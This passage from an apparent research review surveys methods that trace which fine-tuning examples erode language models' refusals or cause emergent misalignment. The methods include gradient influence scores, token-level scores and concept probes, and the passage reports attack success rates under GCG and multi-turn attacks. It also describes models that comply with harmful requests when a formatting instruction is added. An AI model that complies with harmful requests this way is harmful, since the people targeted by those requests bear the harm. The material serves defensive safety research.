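| Short answer | (2, 2) | 2 | 0.71 |
| Long answer | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.89 |

The short answer's dot product is ten times as large as the long answer's. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the sizes of both gradients, so it depends only on the angle between them. The long answer has the higher cosine similarity because its gradient is more closely aligned with the target gradient.

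*LESS* (2024), which presents a method for choosing instruction data to suit a particular task, reported this bias early on. Gradients shrank sharply as answers got longer in every dataset it examined. Choosing data by dot product selected much shorter answers, and models trained on them did markedly worse than models trained on data chosen by cosine, and sometimes worse than models trained on random data. When He and colleagues looked for harmless examples that weaken refusals, they found the same preference for short answers. They found the results hard to interpret and also normalised the gradients.

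Normalising can remove a false effect of length or hide a real one, depending on how the training run averages its loss. Suppose the short answer in the table has 5 tokens and the long one has 100. If training gives every answer equal weight, the dot products are correct to first order. The short answer pushes ten times as hard towards the target, and the cosine removes this difference. If training averages over all the tokens in a batch, which is more usual, each answer's push is proportional to its average gradient times its number of tokens. That gives (10, 10) for the short answer and (20, 10) for the long one, with dot products of 10 and 20, so the short answer's advantage came from the scoring method.

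Even after normalisation, an answer's length can affect its score by changing the gradient's direction, because the opening tokens make up a larger share of a short answer. He et al. also reduced this effect by computing gradients from only the first ten tokens of each answer.

Experiments also disagree on whether short answers weaken refusals. Guan and colleagues found that training on the shortest answers weakened refusals most, and over 90% of the examples with the largest gradients in their study had very short answers. But when Wang and colleagues sorted Dolly by answer length and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on five sets of 1,000 examples, the set with the shortest answers, averaging three tokens, gave the lowest ASR, 1.8%. The two studies used different models, numbers of examples, test requests and judges. The effect of short answers on refusals is therefore not well established, although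 the length bias in the scores is.

Wang and colleagues also tested their own gradient score with and without normalising. Without normalising, the highest-scored set had answers averaging 12 tokens and produced an attack success rate (ASR) of 13.1%, well below the middle set's 41.3%. When the score was normalised, ASR fell steadily from 71.3% for the highest-scored set to 2.6% for the lowest. In that setting at least, normalising removed much more error than it introduced.

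### Harmful and safe reference answers

The selection experiments by He and colleagues are best read as a test of whether gradient scores work on harmless data at all. As the target, they averaged the gradients of ten harmful requests with compliant answers. They scored the examples in Alpaca and Dolly by similarity to that average, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 highest-ranked or the 100 lowest-ranked, and repeated each run five times. Then they added a second reference set, made of the same requests with safe answers, and subtracted the similarity to it. The table gives the average ASR, with standard deviations in brackets:

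| Dataset | Reference answers | Highest-ranked | Lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Harmful only | 46.6% (17.2) | 53.1% (10.5) |
| Alpaca | Harmful and safe | 66.5% (5.5) | 3.8% (1.3) |
| Dolly | Harmful only | 4.9% (1.2) | 47.9% (16.1) |
| Dolly | Harmful and safe | 53.3% (17.4) | 17.5% (12.0) |

The score failed when it used only the harmful reference set. The Alpaca examples it ranked as least harmful did slightly more damage than those it ranked as most harmful, though the 6.5-point gap could be chance, since the standard error was about 9 points. For Dolly, the order was clearly reversed. Adding the safe reference set corrected the order for both datasets, but Dolly's lowest-ranked examples still gave a higher average ASR than random examples (8.2%).

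He et al. suspect that something other than similarity to harmful answers confounded the first version. A likely candidate is whatever harmful and safe answers to the same request have in common, such as their topic and fluent English. Suppose the gradient of the harmful answers is (3, 1) and that of the safe answers is (3, −1), where the first number is what they share. An example with gradient (1, 0) scores 3 against both sets, so it makes both kinds of answer more likely by the same amount, although the harmful score alone makes it look dangerous. An example with gradient (−1, 1) scores −2 against the harmful set and −4 against the safe set, so it reduces the likelihood of refusing more than that of complying, although the harmful score alone makes it look protective. Subtracting the safe score from the harmful score gives 0 for the first example and 2 for the second. This correctly ranks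 the second as more dangerous, because safety depends on how likely the model is to comply compared with refusing.

The same method also worked on GSM8K, a dataset of school maths problems. The attack success rate was 53.4% after training on the 100 highest-ranked examples, 41.0% after training on 100 random ones and 19.4% after training on the 100 lowest-ranked. The three models solved similar shares of new problems. Since every training example was a maths problem, subject matter can't explain the difference in attack success.

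But the scores depend heavily on the reference answers. The Alpaca results above used requests about illegal activities. When hate-speech requests were used instead, the highest-ranked examples gave an ASR of 40.2%, down from 66.5%. The selected examples also changed. With the illegal-activity requests, 45 of the top 100 asked for a list, while with the hate-speech requests, 32 of the top 100 were maths or unit conversions. In a smaller check, cutting the harmful reference set from ten examples to five lowered the ASR from 54.8% to 17.1%. An example is therefore influential only relative to a particular target, so it is worth checking whether patterns in the top 100 hold with a different reference set before reading much into them.

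### Later tests on other models

Wang and colleagues retested this score on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, with Alpaca and Dolly. They split each ranking into five sets of 1,000 examples and fine-tuned on each set. ASR fell steadily from the highest-ranked set to the lowest in only one of the six model-dataset combinations, and in three of them the lowest-ranked set did more damage than the highest.

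This is a demanding test, since noise between runs could easily swap two neighbouring sets. The team also wrote its own version of the score, which subtracts the full similarity to each of two safe reference sets. Anything that harmful and safe answers have in common is therefore added once and subtracted twice, so it no longer cancels out. This may explain some of the failures, but a method that works only with one exact set-up is still of limited use on a new model.

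Their own score, SQSD, compares the update from each example with two directions in weight space. One leads from the original model to a copy fine-tuned on harmful answers, and the other to a copy with extra safety training. ASR fell steadily across the five sets in 10 of 12 settings. This somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the team used the results to help choose the starting checkpoint. The method needs a checkpoint at which safety responds strongly to changes in the weights. In three of the 12 settings, the first choice gave scores that didn't predict the damage consistently, so the team tried another.

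A much simpler baseline, a reward model that rates how safe each example looks without using gradients, produced an average gap of 43.8 points between the first and last sets, compared with 49.9 for SQSD. The reward model's middle sets were often out of order, but it was nearly as good as SQSD at finding the worst examples.

Gradient scores have a clearer advantage when the damaging examples look harmless. Hu and colleagues mixed 1,000 dialogue summaries with 100 examples that give the model a new identity but contain nothing overtly harmful. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on the mixture led to an ASR of 75%, averaged over five seeds. Filtering the text with Llama Guard reduced it only to 53%, while filtering by gradient score reduced it to 1%. When the 100 added examples were openly harmful, Llama Guard cut ASR from 98% to 7%, and the gradient score cut it to 1%. Ranking the ordinary contents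 of Alpaca is harder because, unlike these mixtures, it may not contain a distinct group of bad examples.

### Retraining on bad advice

Paulo and colleagues ran the most careful retraining test so far, which measured emergent misalignment rather than lost refusals. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 5,900 examples of bad advice, with separate datasets for cars, careers and education. They then sampled ten replies from each model to each of 44 questions. A judge model graded the replies from 0 to 9, and grades below 3 counted as misaligned.

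To get the target gradient, they took replies from the misaligned model and weighted each by how far its grade was above or below the average for that question. Good and bad replies to the same question therefore have weights of opposite sign, and what they share cancels, much as with the safe reference set. They computed two scores for every example, one with EK-FAC and one with plain cosine similarity. They ran each retraining condition 12 times, using four initialisations and three data orders.

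After training on all the career advice, about 45% of replies were misaligned. The team then removed a fifth of the examples in different ways:

| Fifth removed | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| None, or a random fifth | about 45% |
| Highest influence | about 40% |
| Lowest influence | nearly 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | little change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

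WildGuard, a classifier that labels requests and replies as harmful or safe, labelled all the bad advice as unsafe, so the team ranked examples by its confidence. Twelve runs per condition are enough to reliably detect a difference a little larger than the standard deviation between runs, so the 5-point fall would be reliable if that deviation is about 4 points or less. The gap of nearly 15 points between removing the highest and the lowest fifth is much less likely to be noise, and the same pattern appeared in the other two datasets. Repeating examples to keep the number of training steps constant made almost no difference.

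The scores were informative across the whole ranking. When the team trained on one tenth of the data at a time, the most influential tenth gave a misalignment rate about 20 points above that of a random tenth, and the least influential tenth gave a rate about 20 points below. The rate generally fell between these extremes, though not perfectly steadily. EK-FAC did only slightly better than the cosine, so its compute-intensive correction helped little in this setting.

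WildGuard may have done poorly here only because it has trouble ranking examples that are all bad. To check this, the team tested a mixture of half good and half bad advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, scoring 0.9998 against 0.917 for EK-FAC, where guessing scores 0.5. Yet removing the fifth of examples with the highest EK-FAC scores led to slightly less misalignment than removing the fifth with the highest WildGuard scores, even though it removed fewer bad examples. Some pieces of bad advice evidently contribute more to misalignment than others, and a harmfulness label doesn't capture that difference.

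Part of the difference may come from how well the model learns from an example at all. Models trained on the least influential fifth gave bad career advice slightly under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full dataset. A low score may therefore sometimes mean that the model doesn't learn the behavior in the example well, and so also learns little harmful behavior in other areas.

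### Disagreement between models

An example's influence depends on the model as well as the example. Paulo and colleagues scored the same data with models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The rank correlations between most models were 0.3 to 0.6 for the advice on cars, and some were negative for careers and education. Noise in the scores explains only part of this disagreement, because different seeds of one model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85.

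In the retraining tests, filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores still helped, but the difference in results between removing the highest-scoring fifth and the lowest-scoring fifth was smaller than with OLMo's own scores. Scores from models in the same family didn't clearly agree more than scores from models in different families.

The earlier results for refusals fit this pattern. When He and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-Chat to choose 100 Alpaca examples and then fine-tuned the same model on them, ASR was 53.5 points higher than with random examples. With the same 100 examples, the gap was 33 points for Llama-2-13B-Chat, 17 for Llama-3-8B and 15 for Gemma-7B. A ranking from one model is a reasonable first guess for another, but showing that certain examples are dangerous in general requires scores from several models.

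### Length, loss and a five-part rubric

Paulo and colleagues then tried to find out why some examples mattered more than others. They removed examples by length and by training loss, but neither ranking usefully separated more harmful examples from less harmful ones. Then they had a language model rate each example on five qualities: how wrong the advice was, how much harm it could do, how vulnerable the user seemed, how subtle the error was and how confident the answer sounded. Overconfidence and wrongness correlated moderately with influence, but choosing training data by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence did.

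The most and least influential examples give some idea of what the rubric picked up. One of the most influential gives someone returning to work the absurd advice to explain a career gap by claiming to have been undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential is merely unhelpful, recommending a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years' experience who had asked for an advanced one. But another of the least influential advises explaining a gap by saying that technology was changing too quickly, which is not very sensible.

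Length's failure to explain the scores is weak evidence that length doesn't matter, because the answers in these datasets are mostly two or three sentences long and the cosine score had already removed the effect of gradient size. A dataset that mixes one-word answers with long essays could give a different result. The rubric's failure is more informative because its five qualities were the team's best guesses. Either the important property wasn't on the list, or it is a combination that separate ratings don't capture, or part of it isn't visible in the text.

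### Groups of examples and unfinished training

An influence score estimates the effect of one example, but people use the scores to remove hundreds. Adding up the scores for a group assumes that the examples don't affect one another, and the bad-advice experiments show that this assumption can be badly wrong. The original OLMo model gave misaligned replies less than 5% of the time. Paulo and colleagues found that training on all the career advice raised this rate by about 40 percentage points, and training on a random 5% of it raised the rate slightly more. If every example contributed an equal share, the random 5% would have raised it by only about 2 points.

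The examples evidently substitute for one another. Removing any one changes almost nothing because the model learns the same thing from the others, although together they cause the whole effect. For the same reason, low-influence examples aren't harmless. A model trained only on them still became misaligned, though less so. The scores can therefore be useful for ranking examples without predicting how much a group of them will change the result. Datamodels instead estimate effects from many actual training runs.

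We can see where the error comes from by taking two steps, first on example 1 and then on example 2. The first step changes the gradient of the second example, so the total movement is

change in θ ≈ −η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁

where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients at the start and H₂ is the Hessian of the second example's loss. The first part is what the scores add up, and the second is an interaction they ignore. One such interaction is tiny, but a run of n steps has about n²/2 pairs, so relative to the first part the error grows in proportion to n × η.

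Hu and colleagues prove a related result for removing a single example. The effect of leaving it out equals the learning rate η times the average dot product over the run, plus an error of order nη², where n is the number of training steps. Their main experiments had roughly 410 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, so the error relative to the main term is of order nη, or about 0.04. This doesn't mean the error is 4%, because the theorem leaves out a constant that depends on the size of the gradients and the curvature. The theorem also averages the dot product over the models encountered during training, while the practical method uses only the starting model.

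The version with the inverse Hessian has a different problem. As Hu and colleagues point out, classical influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to machine learning in 2017, describe small changes around a fixed minimum. Fine-tuning usually stops after one or a few epochs, long before reaching a minimum. The gradients then don't cancel, so the equation behind the formula doesn't hold. The curvature can also be negative in some directions, and dividing by −0.1 multiplies the estimate by −10. EK-FAC's curvature estimates can't be negative, which prevents the sign reversal, but the score then measures something slightly different from the quantity in the derivation.

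Paulo and colleagues trained for a single epoch, and their influence scores still predicted the results of retraining. The scores can therefore be useful even when training is unfinished, but in that case the justification for using them comes from the retraining tests rather than the formula. Those tests cover few models and mostly concern emergent misalignment.

### Damage from curvature

A more radical objection is that the first-order part may be the wrong thing to measure. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning on harmless data can start in a direction unrelated to safety and then bend towards one that affects it.

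The argument assumes three conditions. First, refusals depend on a few directions in weight space, and small changes along them greatly weaken refusals. Second, the gradient of the harmless task initially has almost no component in those directions. Third, the curvature of the task's loss shifts the weight updates towards those directions as training continues.

Two weights are enough to show the effect. Let x matter for the task and y for refusals, let both start at 0, and let the fine-tuning loss be

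L = −x + kxy

At the start, the gradient is (−1, 0), so training changes only x, and a first-order score for damage to refusals is zero. As x grows, the gradient in the y direction becomes kx, so training moves y too. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about −kt²/2. If the damage to refusals is λy²/2, it is then about λk²t⁴/8.

Springer and colleagues prove the general version. Under the three conditions, damage early in training grows at least in proportion to the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies it by 16. If the initial gradient pointed towards the sensitive directions, the damage would grow with the square of the time, and doubling the time would multiply it by only 4. A dataset whose initial gradients look safe could therefore still do severe damage later in training.

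They describe this collapse as inevitable, but that follows only if the third condition holds. They didn't measure that condition because the calculation takes too much compute for models of this size. They instead measured how much of the total weight change from fine-tuning lies in the directions that refusals depend on. This overlap would be large whether the path curved towards those directions or went straight to them, so it can't show that curvature was responsible.

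The overlap was only partly successful as a predictor. In full fine-tuning of Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, it was higher for bad medical advice, risky financial advice and openly harmful data than for ordinary data. With LoRA, the relationship was unclear. The overlap also failed to separate ordinary data from 100 Alpaca examples picked by the gradient method of He and colleagues, the only set in the experiment that both looked harmless and was chosen for being damaging.

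Those 100 examples pose another problem for the theory. A score based on first-order gradients picked them out, which it shouldn't have been able to do if all the damage came from curvature. In full fine-tuning, they raised the average harmfulness grade of Llama's replies to 3.70 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.76 for 100 random Alpaca examples. For Qwen, the averages were 3.68 and 2.92. With LoRA, however, the picked examples did no more damage to Llama than random ones, and the results have no error bars.

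The evidence on timing is also mixed. According to the curvature argument, movement towards the sensitive directions should start slowly and then speed up. But when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on dialogue summaries, most of the rise in ASR came within the first ten steps. Wang and colleagues saw something closer to this pattern in Qwen3-8B, whose safety declined gently and then collapsed. However, its weights moved fastest towards the harmful direction in that study early on and slowed down later. This is only weak evidence against the curvature argument, because that direction isn't the same as the ones in the theory.

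Curvature is also a bigger problem for scores computed once, before training, than for gradient scores in general. In the example with two weights, the gradient in the y direction is zero at the start but 0.1k by the time x reaches 0.1, so a score computed there would detect the danger. TracIn, the 2020 method behind several of these scores, adds up dot products from checkpoints during training. Wang and colleagues found that the choice of checkpoint matters a great deal. When they computed SQSD at a point where safety responded little to changes in the weights, the ASR from its highest-ranked set fell from 71.3% to 38.4%. To measure how much the first score misses, one could score the same harmless dataset at the start and at several later checkpoints, then retrain on the top examples from each.

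## From influential examples to the properties they share

An influence score can identify damaging examples without showing what is wrong with them. To find the problem, researchers have looked for patterns in the examples a score selects, scored individual tokens, and scored examples against concepts inside the model. Each approach produces a label, such as "overconfident wording", that researchers then need to test separately.

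### Inspecting the examples a filter removes

Reddy and colleagues scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular public dataset for training chat models. Their targets were 43,469 unsafe answers from a collection called SafeRLHF. To save compute, they took gradients from only the last four blocks of a small Qwen model and compressed them, so the whole job took about an hour on eight GPUs. They then removed the fifth of Tulu 3 whose gradients were most similar to those of the unsafe answers and trained four models on the rest, with three seeds each. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) under GCG, the attack that appends an optimised string to each request:

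| Removed from Tulu 3 | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Olmo-2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| A random fifth | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| The least safe fifth, according to a judge model | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| The top fifth by the score of He and colleagues | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| The top fifth by the new gradient score | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

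The new score gave the lowest attack success rate in all four models. It also did best against an attack that builds up to the harmful request over several turns, and the models kept most of their other abilities. The judge read both the request and the answer, so whatever the gradients picked up wasn't obvious from the content.

Part of the improvement may come from a change in the mix of datasets. Tulu 3 combines many smaller datasets, and random removal takes about a fifth of each. The gradient filter took 7.9% of NuminaMath, a set of maths problems, but 41.0% of WildGuardMix, a set of safety examples. Randomly removing as many examples from each dataset as the gradient filter did would show how much the choice of individual examples matters.

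The filter was meant to improve safety, but it removed safety examples at twice the average rate. One removed example is a plain refusal of a request about sharing illegal pornography. This probably happened because the score doesn't use safe reference answers, which would cancel out what refusals and harmful answers have in common. The score from He and colleagues does use them, yet it did worse here, and it isn't clear why. Losing too many refusals might explain why Llama-3.2-1B's ASR went back up to 39.0% when the team removed 40% of the data instead of 20%.

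Reddy and colleagues compared the words in removed and kept examples within each subset to find out what the removed ones had in common. In NuminaMath, the removed examples more often contained failed tool runs, in which the assistant's Python code produces an error message and the assistant tries again. In two other subsets, they more often contained simple requests to write a Python function, and arithmetic that tracks quantities through a story without using algebra. The team suggests that the direct answers in these examples may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance. Length doesn't explain the pattern, since the removed examples were clearly shorter in only 6 of the 11 largest subsets.

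Reddy and colleagues call these patterns suggestive and don't claim that they cause the regression. In their data, error messages were 1.71 times as common among removed NuminaMath examples as among kept ones, but the filter removed so little of NuminaMath that about 87% of the examples with error messages stayed in the training data. Failed tool runs are therefore unlikely to account for much of the fall in ASR.

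The explanation about direct answers also fits some subsets better than others. In CodeAlpaca, a set of programming tasks, the filter was more likely to remove general discussions of software architecture and slightly more likely to keep answers with runnable code. In two multilingual subsets, it removed English examples more often than non-English ones, although fine-tuning in other languages can weaken refusals. The team suggests that Tulu 3's unusually clean data may be the reason. Another possible reason is that the unsafe target answers are in English, so English examples resemble them more.

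The patterns might change with the scoring model. Reddy and colleagues separately tested whether insecure code scored higher than secure code when the targets were harmful replies from models with emergent misalignment. A misaligned Mistral model scored the insecure example higher in 86.5% of random pairs, and a misaligned Qwen model did so in 60.4%. When Qwen scored the code against Mistral's harmful replies instead of its own, the figure fell to 24.7%, meaning secure code usually scored higher.

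As a direct test, the team proposes removing only the NuminaMath examples with Python error messages, retraining and measuring ASR. The comparison should be a model trained without an equal number of other NuminaMath examples. These shouldn't be chosen to match the error-message examples on influence score, because that score may already include the effect of the error messages. Detecting a 2-point fall in ASR would take nearly 30 runs per version, because ASR had a standard deviation of about 2.6 points among the unfiltered Llama-3.2-1B runs.

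Even a clear fall would show only that these examples matter, not why, since problems that cause coding errors may also be harder or longer. Editing the examples would be more informative than removing them. In a typical removed example, the assistant's first attempt fails and the second works, so a script could delete the failed attempt and keep the problem and the working solution.

### Attribution to tokens

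A single answer can contain a wrong fact, a confident tone and an abrupt opening, and a score for the whole example can't separate them. Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, score each token instead. They studied emergent misalignment, using a public version of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice. A token's score is

s = log p₁(token) − log p₀(token)

where p₀ is the probability the original model gives the token and p₁ is the probability after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning raises "completely" from 2% to 10%, its score is log 5, or 1.6. If it raises "insulin" from 60% to 72%, the score is log 1.2, or 0.18. This needs no gradients for individual tokens, only the probabilities from the two models. As a check, the team also applied a quarter of the weight change and multiplied the resulting score by four. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.81.

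The top 5% of the 409,330 answer tokens accounted for 32% of the total positive score. The highest-scoring tokens included few medical terms but many words such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", which the team calls a register of unwarranted certainty. Words in this register made up 5.3% of all answer tokens but 12.9% of the total score in the top 1%. Results for a Qwen model were similar.

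This kind of score favors rare words. A probability can't rise above 1, so a token's score can't exceed −log p₀, its surprisal under the original model. A token that starts at 90% can score at most 0.1, while one that starts at 1% can score up to 4.6. Scores correlated with surprisal at 0.68 in Llama, so the register words might score highly only because the original model gave them low probability.

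To control for this, Masud and Parvez sorted the tokens into five equal groups by surprisal. Within each group, they divided the share of register words among the highest-scoring tokens by their share among all tokens. A value of 1 means that register words are no more common among high scorers than elsewhere:

| Model | Most predictable fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Least predictable fifth |
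|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1.76 | 1.03 | 1.86 | 2.18 | 2.02 |
| Qwen | 1.10 | 0.78 | 1.07 | 1.59 | 1.59 |

In Llama, register words remained overrepresented in every group. In Qwen, the median ratio was only 1.10, and the team concludes that rarity largely explains the pattern there. That median understates the remaining overrepresentation, because the ratio was still 1.59 in the two least predictable groups, where high scores are easiest to get. But surprisal also varies within each group, especially the last one, so rarity may still explain some of the overrepresentation in both models.

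For the causal test, they fine-tuned smaller models on the same bad advice but masked 40% of the answer tokens. Masking leaves a token in the text, where the model can still read it, but drops it from the loss, so the model isn't trained to produce it. The table gives the share of misaligned replies to eight questions that had nothing to do with medicine:

| Model | No fine-tuning | No mask | Random 40% masked | Highest-scoring 40% masked |
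|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.0% | 8.6% | 8.0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.0% | 4.5% | 6.4% | 0.1% |

Each figure comes from one training run and 800 replies. The difference is still striking, and it appeared in both families.

The random mask is an incomplete control because it matches the number of masked tokens but not how much the model could learn from them. A token's loss at the start of training is its surprisal, and high-scoring tokens tend to be surprising. Suppose an answer has four tokens with a loss of 3 and six with a loss of 0.5, for a total of 15. Masking the four high-loss tokens removes 12, or 80% of the loss, while masking four at random removes 40% on average. The model trained with the targeted mask might therefore stay aligned simply because it learned much less overall.

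Other work makes this a serious possibility. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) masked the 20% to 24% of tokens that the model found least predictable, whether or not they were harmful. This nearly eliminated the damage that fine-tuning did to performance on other tasks, and generally worked better than masking random or predictable tokens.

Masud and Parvez tested for reduced learning by measuring perplexity on held-out bad medical answers. The Llama model's perplexity was 12.5 with the targeted mask and 6.3 with no mask, so it did learn less. Perplexity with the targeted mask was 3.7 times as high as with the random mask on register words, but only 1.3 times as high on medical terms. This difference is partly expected, since the targeted mask fell mostly on register words. A more useful check would be to ask the masked model medical questions.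 If it still gave bad medical advice but behaved well elsewhere, reduced learning would be a much weaker explanation. Masud and Parvez also suggest a random mask matched on surprisal, which would address the problem directly.

The masking test is even weaker evidence about the register. Register words made up only about 5% of the tokens, so even if the mask covered all of them, at least 87% of the masked tokens were something else. The experiment therefore tests the score rather than the label. Testing the label would require masking only the register words and comparing the result with masking the same number of equally surprising words of other kinds.

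The word list mixes tone with content because it includes "not", "never", "skip", "unnecessary" and "safe". If an answer says it is not necessary to finish a course of antibiotics, deleting "not" makes the advice correct, so the word affects content, not only tone. Rewriting the bad advice in hedged language while keeping the same false claims would separate the effect of tone from that of content. The rubric test by Paulo and colleagues is a reason not to expect too much, since ratings for overconfidence and other qualities were less useful than influence scores for choosing data.

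Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied lost refusals token by token in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*. They compared a fine-tuned model's predictions with those of the original model and of a deliberately unsafe copy. The largest shifts towards the unsafe copy came in the first few tokens of an answer, which fits the evidence that refusals depend on how an answer begins. Masking the first five tokens of every training answer improved safety but made the model worse at following ordinary instructions. Some later tokens also shifted, including "crime" and words with no harmful meaning.

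To choose which tokens to mask, Li and colleagues use the difference between two models' log-probabilities:

s = log p(token | unsafe model) − log p(token | useful model)

The unsafe model is trained on harmful answers, and the useful model is trained on good examples of the intended task. A rare word scores zero if both models assign it the same low probability, so rarity distorts this score less than the one in *TAME*. But the score reflects every difference between the two training sets. If the harmful answers discuss crime and the good examples don't, "crime" may score highly even in a harmless history lesson.

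### Attribution through concepts inside the model

Influence scores usually need a target answer, which contains much more than the behaviour of interest. *Concept Influence* gives the example of a misaligned model's reply about revenge, which also mentions identity checks, privacy and free speech laws. The training examples that most influenced this reply fell into groups such as legal terms, tax relief and food, which have little to do with violence.

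The team's solution is to replace the target answer with a direction in the model's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. One way to get a direction for "evil" is to average the activations over evil replies and subtract the average over ordinary ones. If v is the direction and a is the activation for a reply, the dot product v · a measures how strongly the concept is present. It has a gradient, so it can serve as the behaviour in the influence formula:

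influence on the concept = −∇(v · a) · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)

The paper also derives two faster approximations. The vector filter is v · a for the training answer. The projection difference is that value minus v · a for the answer the model would have given on its own. Suppose that in one example the training answer measures 5 on the evil direction and the model's own answer measures 4.5, while in another they measure 3 and 0. The vector filter ranks the first example higher, but the second would probably change the model more, and the projection difference ranks it higher, at 3 compared with 0.5. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 seconds with the projection difference and almost 20 minutes with the full method.

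For the retraining tests, the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four half-flawed datasets, which covered opinions, medical advice, code and maths. Removing the highest-scoring examples made the models less evil, as rated by a judge model, and training on only those examples usually made them more evil. For example, Qwen's evil score was about 1 out of 100 after training on all the code data, and about ten times as high after training on only the highest-scoring examples. The full method worked best for evil traits in Qwen. The vector filter sometimes failed entirely on the maths data, where wrong sums look nothing like evil replies.

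The vector filter, the simplest method, did best on more ordinary data. Fine-tuning a Qwen2 base model on OASST1, a set of volunteer-written conversations, raised its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of the data that the filter rated safest gave a score of 0.8, with the same score for general ability. These changes are small on a 100-point scale, and the evil score measures an evil persona, not refusals.

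The team used a sparse autoencoder to find the properties that influential examples share. This second network breaks activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has a short description, and the team added up the influence scores of the examples that activate it. For the reply about revenge, the top features concerned slavery and race relations, conspiracy theories and crime. Removing groups of examples ranked this way reduced the evil trait more than removing groups ranked by ordinary influence scores.

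This still doesn't show that those topics cause misalignment. The top features were active almost exclusively in the flawed half of the data, so there were hardly any good answers on those topics. Removing the "slavery and race relations" group may have worked because it efficiently picked out extreme opinions. A better test would add careful answers on slavery and extreme answers on topics such as gardening.

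Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, applies a similar method to lost refusals. They studied OLMo 2 7B before and after preference training, which shows a model pairs of answers and makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. After this training, the model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, but only when the request included a formatting instruction. For example, it always refused to spread false information about a competitor, but it complied 95% of the time when asked to do so in "no more than 50 words".

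The researchers built a probe direction from 150 requests of this kind by subtracting the activations for the old reply from those for the new one. For each training pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted one, then ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the probe. In the highest-ranked pairs, the request was harmful, the accepted answer complied and the rejected answer refused.

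They then changed the 30,000 highest-ranked of about 378,000 pairs and retrained the model. Removing these pairs cut harmful replies by 63%, more than removing pairs chosen by a judge model or by gradients, though those two methods did better for the smallest removals. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers instead cut harmful replies by 78% but made the model slightly worse at maths.

Swapping which answer is preferred comes unusually close to changing only one property. Both versions contain the same requests and answers, so topic, length and register are identical. The comparison shows that the preference matters, but the swapped pairs also teach the model to refuse, so the swap does more than undo the original damage.

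The role of the formatting instructions is less clear. Many of the highest-ranked requests contained detailed instructions, and the behaviour depends on them. But using the judge to select for both toxicity and obedience to such instructions worked no better than using it to select for toxicity alone. Comparing a run that removes harmful pairs with formatting instructions to one that removes equally many harmful pairs without them would help settle this.

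Grouping the pairs by source gave unstable results too. Twenty language models had written the answers, and Goodfire tried to identify the four most responsible for the harmful replies. Dropping every pair that involved one group of four cut harmful replies by 84%, but each ranking method picked a different group. If the 20 models contributed equally, dropping any four would discard over a third of the data, so the 84% isn't directly comparable with the result of removing 30,000 pairs.

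In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) tried to explain refusals with many features at once. They picked 75 sparse autoencoder features in Llama-3.2-3B that differed between harmful and harmless requests, and used them to fit a regression that predicts the log-probability of a reply beginning "I can't". They then calculated how one training step on each of 200 examples would change the regression's coefficients.

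The regression summarizes the model poorly. On a mix of harmful and harmless requests, it predicted refusal correctly 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. Its coefficients are also hard to interpret. The feature with the largest positive coefficient, described as detecting general requests for information, was actually associated with fewer refusals. Habibi and colleagues think it offset other features in the regression. Another feature responded to both conspiracy theories and the subject lines of office emails, so no single label fits it.

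The method also flagged training examples that mostly affected unintended features. Removing those a human reviewer judged misdirected raised accuracy to 84.0%, from 79.5% when training on all 200 examples. The difference is nine replies out of 200, from one seed, with no comparison against removing the same number of examples at random. The gain came mainly from fewer refusals of harmless requests, so it doesn't show which data make a model stop refusing harmful ones.

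### When a label fits but doesn't matter

These methods depend on choices researchers make in advance. Masud and Parvez wrote the list of register words, and *Concept Influence* uses "evil" as a concept. Sparse autoencoders offer many more features, but someone still has to select and describe them. If the important property isn't among the options, a method may attribute the effect to another property that often occurs with it.

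Suppose a dataset contains recipes from one website, and they weaken refusals because every answer begins "Sure thing!" A researcher who sorts the data into cooking, medicine and law will find that cooking has the most influence. Removing the recipes will reduce the attack success rate (ASR), which will seem to confirm that cooking is the cause. But legal answers with the same opening would also weaken refusals, and recipes from another website would be harmless. The researcher would discover the mistake only by changing the opening and the topic separately.

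A less demanding check is to select data using the label alone and retrain. If examples that fit the label do as much damage as those with high influence scores, the label may be roughly right. The Tulu 3 experiment included a test of this kind for unsafe content, using a judge to rate the examples. Removing the examples the judge rated least safe barely changed ASR in the three small models, while removing those selected by the gradient score cut it by 7 to 11 points, so visibly unsafe content can explain little of the gradient score's effect.

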